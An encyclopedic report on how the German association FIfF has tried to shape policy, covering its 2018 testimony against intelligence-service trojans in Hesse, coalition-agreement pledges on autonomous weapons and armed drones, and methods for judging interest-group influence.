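# FIfF's influence on German policy: parliamentary hearings, coalition agreements and public debate

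## FIfF, its routes into German policy, and how influence is judged

The Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF, or Forum of Computer Professionals for Peace and Societal Responsibility) is a German association of people who work in computing or study it. It campaigns against military uses of information technology and against state surveillance. It is small, with about 700 members in 2021, but its members have written for the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, since the early 1990s. They also advise parties and talk to the press. It is unclear how far this work has changed German policy, and people inside FIfF have given different answers.

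### Founding, aims and leaders

About 200 computer scientists, most of them members of the peace movement, founded FIfF in Bonn on 2 June 1984. FIfF's *[DIGITALISIERUNG] — [FRIEDEN] — [VERANTWORTUNG]* (2021), a brochure on its history and work, traces its origins to peace groups that had formed at German universities since the late 1970s. NATO was then preparing to station new medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe, and the groups feared that a computer error could set off a nuclear strike. Shortly before the founding, they campaigned together under the slogan "Computer scientists warn of programmed nuclear war".

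The founders had also found it hard to start a broad discussion among computer scientists about a constitutional complaint against early-warning and decision systems for nuclear war in Europe. In *40 Jahre FIfF* (2024), the anniversary issue of the association's magazine, FIfF-Kommunikation, founding member Ulrike Erb recalls that the German computer science society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, tolerated such debates only reluctantly. She believes this finally led to a separate organisation. FIfF was modelled on Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group. Trade unionists added concerns about the effect of computers on jobs and working conditions.

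FIfF's aims have since widened to include data protection, sustainability and equal participation, but the aims most relevant to German policy are still peace and civil liberties. FIfF wants governments to outlaw cyberwar and to ban both lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, and their partly autonomous precursors, which armed forces already use. In 2024, together with a working group against armed drones and the research group Informationsstelle Militarisierung, it called for targeted killing with support systems such as Lavender, which Israel has used to mark targets in Gaza, to be outlawed as a war crime. It accepts surveillance by police and intelligence services only within narrow legal limits and under the control of supervisory authorities. The exact scope of these demands matters when comparing them with a law or government programme.

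Christiane Floyd, a professor of software engineering, was FIfF's first chair. Stefan Hügel, a computer scientist from Frankfurt, has been chair since 2009 and also looks after the magazine. Rainer Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, became deputy chair in 2017. FIfF (2026) describes him as co-chair and as an expert witness for parliaments and courts, including the Bundestag and the Federal Constitutional Court. The board usually has ten to fifteen members from different parts of Germany and shapes much of the substantive work.

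FIfF's main tools are those of a learned society with a political purpose. It has published a quarterly magazine, *FIfF-Kommunikation*, since 1988; recent issues include *Digitale Souveränität* (2026). It also holds a conference every autumn. The 2026 programme included FIfF's *Cyberpeace-Slam*, a session of short talks in which Jennifer Menninger spoke on the state of efforts to regulate autonomous weapons. FIfF also issues press releases, open letters and technical analyses, and its regional and working groups run their own projects.

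FIfF does much of this work with other organisations. It belongs to European Digital Rights, a network of digital civil liberties groups, sits on the council of the peace alliance Kooperation für den Frieden, and works with the Chaos Computer Club, Amnesty International and many others. Such alliances give a small group more influence, but they also make it harder to tell which group influenced a decision.

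### How an outside group can reach policy

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) distinguishes four channels through which interest groups shape decisions. They can lobby policy-makers directly, influence public opinion, or help to determine who gets into office. Business also has structural power, because governments take account of where firms might invest. FIfF has no investments to withhold, and its own account of its activities mentions no election campaigning. That leaves direct contact with decision-makers and influence through public opinion.

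The most visible form of direct contact is the public hearing, a session in which a parliamentary committee questions invited experts on a bill or a topic. A quarter of the committee's members can demand one. They do not pick the experts from a neutral register. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026) for a hearing on 23 March 2026, on the bill to implement the EU's AI regulation, has a footnote to each of its ten names stating who proposed the person. Seven came from parliamentary groups:

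| Proposed by | Experts | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (Christian Democrats) | 3 | a technical university, the AI companies' association, the digital industry association Bitkom |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 2 | the federation of consumer organisations, the appliedAI Institute |
| Greens | 1 | a research institute on public administration |
| Die Linke (the Left) | 1 | AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation |

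The committee itself invited the other three, the heads of the federal authorities for networks, IT security and data protection. FIfF was not on the list. An association in its position needs at least one parliamentary group to give it a place, and each group has only a few.

According to the Bundestag's own account of the procedure, hearings sometimes lead to amendments, and governments or parliamentary groups have even dropped bills after most or all of the experts judged them unsuitable or harmful. But hearings come late, when a bill already exists and its supporters have usually settled on the main points.

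A coalition agreement comes much earlier. It is the written programme that parties sign before they form a German government. A single party seldom wins a majority, so after an election the prospective partners negotiate what they will do in office. Working groups of politicians draft the chapters, each group covering one policy field, and the party leaders settle what the groups cannot. Each party then approves the text through its own bodies or a vote of its members. The agreement binds the partners politically, but it cannot be enforced in court.

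Outsiders have no formal seat in these negotiations, and there is no equivalent of the footnoted list of experts. An association that wants a particular sentence in the agreement does best to start before the election, with party manifestos and the politicians likely to do the drafting. FIfF reports in the brochure that its members have served as invited experts in party working groups, but it does not name the parties or occasions. Such contact could bring an idea into a manifesto and from there into an agreement.

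Open letters and press work aim to influence policy indirectly, through public opinion. They cost little and need no invitation. FIfF has also used the courts. In Berlin, the police may search people without specific suspicion in places they classify as crime hot spots, and for a long time they kept the classification and boundaries of one such area, around Rigaer Straße, secret. After several refusals, FIfF collected donations, sued under freedom of information law and, by its own account, won on four of five points. FIfF says the authorities have published such areas as a matter of principle ever since. If so, the lawsuit led fairly directly to a change in official practice, although the change concerns only transparency in one city and did not affect the police's power to search.

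Some FIfF members also work inside the state. The best documented case is Ingo Ruhmann, a founding member who sat on FIfF's board from 1991 to 1998. Creative Bureaucracy Festival's *Ingo Ruhmann* (2024), a speaker profile, lists him as head of a unit in the Federal Ministry of Education and Research and adds that he has written expert reports for the Bundestag and the European Parliament. But the unit dealt with funding for school infrastructure, so his post is poor evidence of a FIfF route into defence or policing policy. Civil servants also work for the minister, not for an association.

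### Testing for influence

One way to judge whether FIfF has influence is to survey groups about themselves or each other, or to ask outside observers, a method Dür calls "attributed influence". It is simple and in principle covers every channel at once, but it measures perceived influence. Groups may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür notes that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organisations.

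FIfF's own statements show how difficult it is to judge its influence. According to the 2021 brochure, members bring their expertise "effectively" into politics. Floyd, writing in FIfF-Kommunikation three years later, says that FIfF "is not a political actor", though it concerns itself with political matters. In the same issue, Ruhmann and Ute Bernhardt, another former board member, recall that two board members described the digitalisation of conflict to the Bundestag in the early 1990s and presented possible measures to limit it. In their judgement, the forecasts from FIfF's circle were right but the warnings went unheard. These views are informed, but they cannot establish how much influence FIfF has had. Three other tests rely less on opinion.

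**Access** concerns whether decision-makers heard the group at all. *Der Zugang öffentlicher und wirtschaftlicher Interessen zum Deutschen Bundestag*, a study of public and business interests in the Bundestag, adopts Binderkrantz and Pedersen's definition, which requires that a group seek access and that a gatekeeper grant it. Dür treats access as one of the things a researcher examines when reconstructing a decision, not as a separate method. For FIfF it deserves separate treatment, because hearings leave lists of names while most other contacts leave no record. Informal access is much harder to document. Ruhr University Bochum (2021) reports that the political scientist Florian Spohr obtained data on who held door passes to the Bundestag only because a court had forced the parliament's administration to release it.

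Politicians can hear an expert without acting on the advice, and they have their own reasons for choosing whom to invite. According to Spohr's data, the governing parliamentary groups invite public interest groups specifically to support government initiatives, and are more likely to call on business lobbies to point out where a government bill needs changing. An invitation can therefore mean that the politicians already agreed with the expert. Opposition groups have a similar motive to invite witnesses who will criticise the bill. In either case, the testimony may add authority to a position the politicians already held.

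**Preference attainment** compares what a group wanted with what it got. The cause does not matter at this stage, only the match. The great advantage is that the test can pick up influence that nobody saw being exercised, for instance in private conversations. A more careful version also asks where things stood at the outset. Dür describes a study of European Commission proposals in which Schneider and Baltz placed the group's ideal position, the starting position of the responsible national ministry and the final national position on a scale. Written as a formula, with *P* for the group's ideal, *S* for the starting position and *F* for the final one, their measure is:

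influence = |*P* − *S*| − |*P* − *F*|

The result is positive if the outcome moved towards the group and negative if it moved away. But outcomes can move for many other reasons, such as public opinion, a stronger ally or an outside event, and it is difficult to exclude them all. Dür therefore expects the method to overestimate influence.

It can also understate influence. Political decisions often bundle several questions together, so a group may win the clause it cares about and lose everything else. A group with far-reaching demands can also shift a text considerably and still end up far from its goal. Dür makes this objection to a variant of the method that scores actors in pairs by whose position was closer to the final decision. The objection applies to FIfF, whose proposed ban on autonomous weapons would include systems already in service.

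**Process tracing** follows a decision step by step to see whether the group's action contributed to it. The researcher establishes what the group wanted, what it did, whom it reached, how those people responded, how far the outcome reflects the demand, and whether the group was satisfied with it. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists and the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the EU's internal market. As evidence of the Round Table's influence, Cowles cited its access to key decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in the decisions, and the timing of both. Parts of this work can be automated. *Business interests, public interests, and experts in parliamentary committees* (Cross, Eising and colleagues, 2021) compared texts by computer to identify amendments to Bundestag bills, and used these to assess the effect of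 information given in public hearings in 2004, 2007 and 2011.

The chain usually has gaps because conversations go unrecorded and drafts disappear. Interviews can fill some of them, but groups like to claim influence and politicians like to deny it. A researcher who insists on evidence for every link will therefore miss some influence, so Dür expects this method to underestimate it. A busy campaign is not evidence of influence either, since associations also campaign to win new members or satisfy existing ones.

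Because the two methods tend to err in opposite directions, Dür recommends combining them. Suppose, as an invented example, that an association begins a campaign in 2023 for a complete ban on a police surveillance technique. On a scale from 0 (free use) to 10 (complete ban), it wants 10. A party that later joins the government adopted a position of 7 at its 2021 congress, and the 2025 coalition agreement is also at 7. Crediting the association would be a mistake, because the party adopted its position two years before the campaign began. With the 2021 resolution as the starting point, the formula gives |10 − 7| − |10 − 7| = 0. Yet the association celebrates, and an observer who compares only its demand with the result will agree that it came close to its goal.

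That zero may also be wrong. Perhaps the other coalition partner wanted 3, and the party held out for 7 because the association had supplied its negotiators with good arguments. The association would then have had influence, by preventing a worse result. The published agreement would be the same whether or not this happened, and only dated drafts, notes from the negotiations or testimony from people on both sides could settle the question.

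## Testimony before the Bundestag and state parliaments

FIfF gave its best-documented testimony to the Hessian state parliament (Landtag) in Wiesbaden. On 8 February 2018, the parliament's interior committee held a public hearing on a bill to reorganise the state's domestic intelligence service, the Landesamt für Verfassungsschutz. The governing parties, the Christian Democrats (CDU) and the Greens, had introduced the bill in November 2017. Two of its clauses would have let the service use state trojans, software that an authority secretly installs on a device to read communications or stored data. According to FIfF, the committee invited the association because of these clauses. Rainer Rehak wrote a 19-page statement and spoke for FIfF.

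He was one of 25 experts at the session, which lasted more than five hours, according to Biselli's *25 Experten lassen kaum ein gutes Haar an hessischem Geheimdienstgesetz*. The committee's chair told them that members had already read the written opinions and asked them to keep to the main points. Biselli's report is detailed but not neutral. It first appeared on netzpolitik.org, a news site that campaigns for digital rights, and one of the site's authors, Constanze Kurz, testified at the hearing.

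### Why a trojan cannot stop at ongoing communications

Clause 6 of the bill allowed "source telecommunications surveillance", in which a trojan on the device copies messages before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted. It may copy only communications in progress. Clause 8 allowed the "online search", which gives access to the whole device. The drafters classed the first power as a kind of wiretapping and the second as similar to bugging someone's home. They therefore set stricter conditions for the online search and required the government to report to parliament only on that power.

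Rehak (2018), in *Technische und gesellschaftliche Kosten des verdeckten Zugriffs*, argued that this distinction exists in law but not in the software. In both cases the authority has to break into the device, hide the program, update it and finally delete it in the same way. Only the search for data differs, and a few settings in a configuration file control that. He compared the trojan to a submachine gun with a single-shot switch. Nobody would issue such a gun to ordinary patrols with the switch set to "lightly armed", he argued, because the state should give its officers only as much power as their task requires.

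In 2008, the Federal Constitutional Court derived from the constitution a right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems. The judges held that whoever infiltrates a device to intercept communications has already overcome the decisive obstacle to spying on the whole device. But they made an exception for surveillance that technical safeguards and legal rules confine to ongoing communications, to which only the weaker protection of telecommunications secrecy applies. Clause 6 relied on this exception, and Rehak set out to show that no trojan can meet its condition.

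He began with outgoing messages. Common standards for encrypted email, and messengers such as Signal and WhatsApp, encrypt the message itself, not just the connection that carries it. This is rather like putting a password on a file and sending it later, or perhaps never. A trojan has to copy the text before encryption, when nobody can know whether the user will send it. If the user leaves it as a draft, deletes it from the outbox or cancels at the last moment, the authority has recorded something that was never communication.

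Incoming messages raise a different difficulty because the trojan has to read them from the app's message store. To find the new ones, it must sort the messages by date, which means accessing the old ones too. Video calls are the extreme case, because the trojan taps the microphone and camera without any help from the calling software. It has to infer from the system's behaviour when a call is under way. If the inference is wrong, for instance because the user has muted the microphone in the software, the authority records sound and pictures from a private home.

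This reasoning is hard to fault as long as the test is the court's word "exclusively". A legislator who accepted that officials might occasionally collect an unsent draft, provided they deleted it, could still defend the power, but would need a different constitutional standard. Rehak had written that the restriction was impossible to guarantee in principle, but Biselli reports that he was more cautious at the hearing, calling it very difficult, perhaps even impossible.

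Rehak also doubted that anyone could check afterwards what a trojan had done. The program keeps its log on someone else's device, and that device can access any cryptographic key protecting the log. A device that detected the trojan could therefore send the authority forged records with valid signatures. If parliament insisted on the powers, he wanted at least full disclosure and auditing of the source code and a legal limit on the types of device. He noted that the draft clauses covered pacemakers, cars and hospital systems as well as phones.

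### Why open security holes harm everyone

His second argument was that trojans also put people at risk whom the service would never target. To install a trojan secretly, an authority exploits a flaw in the device's software. The same software runs on private laptops and in hospitals, railways and power stations, so criminals can also use any flaw left open for the service. Rehak's example was WannaCry, malicious software that in 2017 infected tens of thousands of systems through flaws that the American intelligence agency NSA had kept for its own use.

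An authority can find such flaws itself or buy them. If its staff can find a flaw, so can others, and the responsible course is to tell the manufacturer. If it buys flaws, it helps fund a market that pays people to sell them instead of reporting them. As examples of sellers with other customers, Rehak named the Italian company Hacking Team, which sold to authorities in Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia, and the makers of FinSpy, a trojan that Bahrain used against dissidents and that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office was about to use.

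WannaCry is good evidence that hoarded security flaws leak, but weaker evidence about Hesse, whose service would have been a small customer. When the state government returned to the subject in 2025, it estimated that a suitable product would have a one-off cost in the single-digit millions of euros, and wanted to look at cheaper cooperation with others first. Rehak's argument works better as a general rule than as an estimate of the damage one authority would do, and he did present it as a rule that no authority should use, trade or withhold security holes.

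He told the committee that the choice was between security in individual cases and the security of everyone in Germany, not between freedom and security. He also disputed the need for trojans, arguing that investigators still had metadata, unencrypted services and the physical movements of suspects, and that in three well-known terrorism cases hacking had been irrelevant or had produced nothing useful. Three cases chosen by an opponent cannot show that trojans are never necessary, but the burden of proof lay with the bill's supporters. FIfF concluded that parliament should strike clauses 6 and 8 without replacement.

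### Others who made the same case

The Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known association of hackers, had made most of the same arguments in a statement submitted three days earlier. In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetz zur Neuausrichtung des Verfassungsschutzes in Hessen*, Kurz, Holz and colleagues (2018) wrote that both powers require the same break-in. They also used the example of the unsent message and said that recording it amounts to capturing thoughts. They cited WannaCry and an estimate that it caused more than four billion euros in damage worldwide.

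Kurz and colleagues went further than Rehak on two points. They argued that a trojan takes time to prepare, so it is poorly suited to the imminent dangers used to justify it. They also argued that the bill would have enabled the service to hack the members of parliament who oversee it, since they use the same standard software as everyone else. As an alternative to abolition, they proposed requiring the service to report security holes, at least in widely used or critical software, and to undergo an independent review before exploiting one.

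At the hearing, the law professor Jan Dirk Roggenkamp said he did not believe that anyone could build a trojan confined to ongoing communications. Gerrit Hornung of the University of Kassel called the trojan rules clearly incompatible with the Constitutional Court's case law and suggested that the service do without the online search. Hannes Federrath of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the computer science society, warned that trojans discourage people from reporting security holes. The Humanistische Union, a civil liberties association, made the same objection in its criticism of the bill.

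The proposal had few supporters. A police union representative welcomed the double requirement of a judge's approval, and a speaker for the detectives' association said in general terms that the service urgently needed the right tools. Biselli judged that nobody offered a substantive argument for giving the service a trojan.

### What parliament passed, and what came back

The Landtag passed the reform in June 2018 without the two trojan powers for the intelligence service. The bill that reopened the question, Hessische Landesregierung's *Gesetz zur Änderung verfassungsschutzrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), confirms this, since it adds the online search as a new power in a new clause, 7a. Clause 6 of the existing act contained no trojan power of its own and only referred to the Article 10 Act, the federal law on telecommunications surveillance.

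But the same reform wrote source surveillance and the online search into the state's police law. Hesse therefore permitted state hacking by the police, but not by the intelligence service.

Half of that restriction lasted three years. In June 2021 the Bundestag amended the Article 10 Act to let federal and state intelligence services use source surveillance, and the amendment took effect in July. Because the Hessian act refers to whichever version of the federal law is in force, the change applied in Hesse without a vote by the state parliament.

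The online search took longer. By 2025 the CDU was governing with the Social Democrats (SPD), and their coalition agreement promised this power. The government argued that extremists increasingly organise online and encrypt their messages. Hessischer Landtag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2025) lists seven speakers at the hearing on 27 August 2025: four law professors, the state's data protection commissioner, a police union representative and an administrative judge. Neither FIfF nor the Chaos Computer Club was among them. The first four speakers discussed legal thresholds and the wording of clauses rather than security holes, and two of them explicitly said the online search was constitutional.

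Werdermann's *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Landesregierung für ein Gesetz zur Änderung verfassungsschutzrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), written for the civil rights litigation group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, called the new power constitutionally doubtful and above all superfluous. In committee the Greens, whose coalition had kept the power out of the act seven years earlier, abstained on the governing parties' amendment to the bill. The Landtag adopted the law on 10 December 2025, and it now lists covert access to computer systems among the service's methods (*Gesetz zur Neufassung des Hessischen Verfassungsschutzgesetzes und zur Änderung weiterer Vorschriften*, Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für das Land Hessen, 2025).

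### Applying the three tests to Hesse

FIfF clearly had access to the committee, which invited it, received a long statement from it and heard its representative. It is not known which parliamentary group, if any, proposed FIfF, so it is impossible to say whether the invitation came from people who already agreed with it.

The preference attainment formula from the previous section requires a scale, and the simplest is the number of trojan powers available to the intelligence service. FIfF wanted none (*P* = 0), and the bill initially included two (*S* = 2).

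| Date | Source surveillance | Online search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018, state reform | no | no | \|0 − 2\| − \|0 − 0\| = 2 |
| July 2021, federal amendment | yes | no | \|0 − 2\| − \|0 − 1\| = 1 |
| December 2025, new state law | yes | yes | \|0 − 2\| − \|0 − 2\| = 0 |

In 2018 FIfF got everything it had asked for in those two clauses, but by the end of 2025 only the delay remained. That delay meant seven years without online searches by the service, a real benefit to people it might otherwise have targeted. The scale is crude because it gives both powers equal weight, ignores the conditions attached to them and leaves out the police. Even the 2018 result was a defeat for Rehak's wider demand that no authority exploit security holes.

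Process tracing initially supports the case for FIfF's influence. FIfF made its demand in writing, Rehak put it to the committee in person, and the clauses were dropped four months later. He appealed to the Greens in environmental terms, telling them that an intact digital environment was at stake and that "we need air to breathe". The Greens needed persuading, since ILMR's *Medienecho (Auswahl) zur Landtagsanhörung in Hessen* (2018), a collection of press reports, includes a newspaper article from the day before the hearing which noted that their parliamentary group did not share the view of the trojan's opponents.

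The record lacks a statement or draft from the negotiations showing which argument changed the group's mind. The Greens also had strong reasons to retreat whatever FIfF said. Their own members had come out against the bill before the hearing, the party had promised at the previous election not to allow trojans for averting dangers, and the next election was due in October.

The compromise also suggests that the argument about security holes did not convince the coalition, since it allowed police trojans, which need the same open flaws. The result fits much better with the argument that a secret service is harder to control than a police force and should have fewer powers. Rehak made that argument too, at some length, but it does not require a computer scientist's expertise, and other people also spoke for critics of the intelligence services.

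In May 2017 the Bundestag's legal affairs committee heard experts on a bill to let criminal investigators use trojans. According to Rehak, the technical experts warned of the same problem, but the Bundestag approved the change in June. The technical objection was at least as strong in Berlin as in Wiesbaden, but the Hessian opponents faced a governing party whose members were already in revolt.

The evidence shows at most that FIfF contributed to a broad and temporarily successful opposition. Its contribution cannot be separated from those of the Chaos Computer Club, the law professors or the Greens' rank and file.

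### The Bundestag and the Constitutional Court

No comparable record has been found for the Bundestag, with a dated hearing, a committee, a nominating group and a written statement in FIfF's name. FIfF describes Rehak as an expert witness for the Bundestag and the Federal Constitutional Court, but this does not establish when he appeared or for whom. A committee's invitation to him as a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute would not be an invitation to FIfF. The same caution applies to Ingo Ruhmann's expert reports. Two board members reportedly gave a presentation to the Bundestag in the early 1990s, which is closer to testimony for FIfF, but the account comes from the association's own circle and dates from long after the event.

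FIfF may still have testified in Berlin, but the Bundestag appearances are weak evidence of influence, because without a bill and a recorded demand there is nothing to compare with the outcome. In the 2017 trojan dispute, FIfF's documented contribution was a press release the day after the vote that accused the governing coalition of mocking IT security and democracy.

The Constitutional Court heard the technical case against trojans more than ten years before the Hessian committee did, but not from FIfF. Rehak opens his statement with a passage from Andreas Pfitzmann, a professor of data security in Dresden, who testified in October 2007 in the proceedings that led to the 2008 judgment. Pfitzmann told the judges that secretly reading someone's most personal computer was less like searching a house than like drugging a person to obtain statements. In April 2016, FIfF joined a public declaration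 on the court's ruling about the Federal Criminal Police Office, but this was a comment on the judgment rather than evidence given to the court.

There is even less evidence of FIfF testimony on military questions. The Bundestag's defence committee held hearings on armed drones on 5 October 2020 and on military cyber operations on 15 March 2021, and Anja Dahlmann of the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH wrote a statement on autonomous weapons for another hearing. There is no evidence that FIfF testified at any of the three. Dahlmann's statement suggests that hearings on autonomous weapons were open to peace researchers, and so to critics of military technology.

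## Coalition agreements and the rejection of autonomous weapons

In their coalition agreements, the German governments formed in 2013, 2018 and 2021 all promised to oppose autonomous weapons. This promise is not clearly a success for FIfF, which has long demanded a ban. It covers far fewer weapons than FIfF wants banned, and the parties first made it eight years before FIfF members signed an appeal to coalition negotiators.

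### The wording from 2013 to 2025

The quotations in the table are translated from the German.

| Agreement | Autonomous weapons | Armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, CDU/CSU and SPD | Ban under international law on "fully automated weapon systems" that "take the decision on using the weapon away from people" | Legal and ethical review before any purchase; inclusion in arms control |
| 2018, CDU/CSU and SPD | Rejection of systems "beyond the control of humans"; "We want to condemn them worldwide" | Lease of Heron TP drones; separate Bundestag decision on arming them |
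| 2021, SPD, Greens and Free Democrats (FDP) | Rejection of "lethal autonomous weapon systems" that are "completely" beyond human control; active work for an international ban | Arming to go ahead within the term |
| 2025, CDU/CSU and SPD | Apparently no pledge | Listed among the technologies the armed forces should receive |

The 2013 wording narrows the promise twice. "Fully automated" leaves out weapons that still need a person for part of their work, and the clause about "the decision on using the weapon" is ambiguous. The ban would cover a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself if "the decision" means every shot, but not if it means the order to switch the gun on.

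In 2018 the partners dropped "fully" and the reference to international law. Dropping "fully" looks like it widened the promise, but the promise covered only weapons *der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen*, roughly "removed from people's power to direct them". The German verb *ächten* can mean to outlaw something or merely to condemn it. *Diplomats vs. Robots* (Rubner, 2020) translates it as "condemn", which fits German diplomacy of the time. According to Rubner, a legal commentator, Germany was seeking non-binding rules that all states could accept and mediating between supporters and opponents of a binding ban.

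The 2021 coalition added the words "lethal" and "completely" to the rejection of autonomous weapons. As a result, it does not cover weapons that are not meant to kill or weapons over which people keep even a little control.

In a hypothetical case, an officer sends a small drone to search ten square kilometres for one hour and can call it back at any time. The drone finds a vehicle and destroys it without requesting approval. By FIfF's definition, this is an autonomous weapon. Whether the 2013 text rejects it depends on which decision counts. The 2018 text probably permits it, since the officer can still direct it, and the 2021 text almost certainly does.

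The 2025 agreement appears to contain no equivalent of these sentences. In April 2026 the government told the Bundestag that it still wanted to prohibit fully autonomous systems beyond human control, but without a commitment in the agreement, members of parliament have no coalition promise to hold the government to.

### FIfF's appeals and the first drone decision

FIfF's first large appeal of these years, the Cyberpeace appeal, concerned cyberweapons. In FIfF-Kommunikation's *Rüstung und Informatik* (2015), FIfF called on the defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, to renounce an offensive cyber strategy, commit Germany not to develop or use cyberweapons, and work for a worldwide ban on them. The same issue carried an article on uncrewed weapon systems, but the appeal's demands did not mention autonomous weapons, so it cannot explain the 2018 pledge.

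The 2021 coalition rejected "hackbacks", counterattacks on an attacker's computers, as a means of cyber defence. This goes some way towards FIfF's first demand, though many IT security specialists had opposed hackbacks too. *Anmerkungen zum Koalitionsvertrag der „Ampel“-Koalition*, by the anti-globalisation network Attac, notes that the coalition also wanted the armed forces to hold their own in cyberspace. The coalition promised parliamentary control over these capabilities, but FIfF had wanted the armed forces to have no cyber weapons at all.

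FIfF worked with ten other organisations in a working group against armed drones. The group held an online hearing on 16 September 2020 and had four demands: no weapons for the leased Heron TP drones, an end to the use of the American air base at Ramstein, an end to the development of a European drone, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. That autumn Hans-Jörg Kreowski wrote an open letter to all members of the Bundestag on behalf of FIfF's board. In the letter, published in FIfF-Kommunikation, he asked opponents of armed drones to stand by their opposition and the other members to reconsider.

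The main argument for arming the drones was that they would protect soldiers in camps abroad. Kreowski replied that, according to FIfF's information, no German soldier had been killed in action in the past ten years, and that armed drones might provoke attacks. The letter was weak on the first point, since German soldiers died in combat in Afghanistan in 2011. His technical argument was stronger. He argued that an armed drone already uses a program to search for targets, and that once a program also fires, its programmers make the decision over life and death long before the attack. FIfF thought no such program could be written to comply with the laws of war.

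In an accompanying article, Kreowski quoted the 2018 pledge and demanded that the government "finally" carry it out. By his count, 30 states supported a ban at the time, and Germany was not one of them. He treated the pledge as a promise others had not kept, rather than as a success of his own.

The same issue also reports that in late October 2020 Rainer Rehak gave the Bundestag's interior committee FIfF's opinion, orally and in writing, on a bill to digitise applications for family benefits. Dated appearances of this kind are otherwise missing from the record of FIfF's testimony. Within a few weeks, FIfF had advised a committee about data protection and written letters about armed drones from outside parliament.

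Kreowski reported that CDU/CSU, the FDP and the far-right AfD wanted armed drones, that the Greens and the Left opposed them, and that the SPD was about to give way. But in December 2020 the SPD's leaders refused, at least for a while, to approve the weapons, saying that the country had not debated the matter enough. The party's defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, resigned from that post in protest.

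This is the closest match between a FIfF demand and a decision on military policy. FIfF's letter went to the right people at the right time, and the SPD, whose votes mattered, did what FIfF asked. But the SPD also had its own long-standing opponents of armed drones and faced an election the following year, and the other groups in the alliance were making the same demand. Crediting the letter would require a statement from an SPD politician or a dated internal paper that names it as a reason.

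### The appeal of 1 November 2021

After the election of September 2021, the SPD, the Greens and the FDP negotiated a coalition. On 1 November, nine days before the parties' working groups were due to deliver drafts, researchers in artificial intelligence and computer science sent a public appeal to the three party leaders and their negotiators. FIfF-Kommunikation's *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021) reprinted it with a short introduction, which ends with the hope that the appeal will do some good. The initiative came mainly from scientists at the University of Oxford, and several FIfF members were among the first signatories.

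The signatories wanted the parties to stop the arming of German drones and to work for a ban on autonomous weapons. They presented these as a single demand because they believed that a software update could turn any modern armed drone into a fully autonomous weapon, and that nobody could prove whether the update had been made. Inspectors can see from outside whether a drone carries missiles, but not whether a person or software decides to fire them. A ban on autonomous weapons that allowed armed drones would therefore be almost impossible to verify, so the signatories concluded that it had to include them.

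The point about verification is hard to answer. The claim about the software update needs qualifying, because an update can remove the human operator but does not enable the drone to tell fighters from civilians. Deutscher Bundestag's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a report by parliament's technology assessment office, found that no armed uncrewed system could yet act purposefully in complex, changing surroundings without any human control. A state willing to accept more mistakes could still switch to autonomous operation. Later procurement plans support part of the warning. ntv's *Bundeswehr will Waffensysteme mit KI aufrüsten können* (2026) reported that the armed forces decided in July 2026 to rely on open software architectures in all future orders so that they could upgrade weapons with AI more quickly.

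In the agreement they published on 24 November, the negotiators rejected the first demand outright and said they would allow drones to be armed to protect soldiers abroad. This ended the SPD's refusal, which had lasted only about eleven months, since December 2020. The Greens had made this easier in June 2021, when a party conference very narrowly voted not to rule out armed drones. In April 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Bundestag's defence and budget committees approved missiles for the leased Heron TPs.

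On a scale where 0 means no armed drones, 1 an open decision and 2 armed drones, the signatories wanted 0. The 2018 agreement stood at 1 and the 2021 agreement at 2, so the preference attainment score is |0 − 1| − |0 − 2| = −1, which means policy moved away from the signatories' position.

The second demand seems to have been more successful, since the 2021 agreement rejects autonomous weapons and promises active work for a ban, although the appeal mentions that the outgoing government already supported one. The signatories also wanted the ban to include armed drones, but the negotiators instead narrowed the earlier promise by inserting "completely".

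### Where the 2013 promise came from

If FIfF influenced the pledge, it must have done so by the autumn of 2013, but there is no evidence that it did. The brochure mentions members advising party working groups. This is too vague to show that any of them took part in the coalition negotiations, although an undocumented conversation remains possible.

Other explanations also fit the timeline. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scholars, had been working on the subject since 2009. Human Rights Watch called for a ban at the end of 2012 and launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with other organisations in April 2013. BAKS (2018), a working paper from the German government's academy for security policy, says that warnings from civil society helped bring about the United Nations talks on these weapons. FIfF belongs to civil society in that broad sense, but so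 do far larger and more specialised groups.

The talks began too late to explain the pledge. Sauer's *Autonome Waffensysteme* records that states first discussed the subject on 13–16 May 2014. But on 15 November 2013, while CDU/CSU and SPD were still negotiating, states had already decided to meet, and the partners presented their text twelve days later. German diplomats could therefore have supplied the idea without help from a campaign.

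Parliament's own technology assessment office had also reported on uncrewed military systems in 2011, though without a special focus on autonomous combat. Drones were controversial in German politics in 2013. The defence ministry had just abandoned the Euro Hawk, an expensive reconnaissance drone, and American drone killings were in the news. The agreement's sentence on fully automated weapons appears next to a rejection of unlawful killings by drones, which suggests that the parties dealt with the two issues together.

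The parties also needed little persuading to make the pledge, because Germany's armed forces neither owned nor planned to buy such weapons. Rubner found in 2020 that all parties agreed that no machine should decide to end a human life without human involvement, though they disagreed about what counts as autonomous and whether a ban should be binding.

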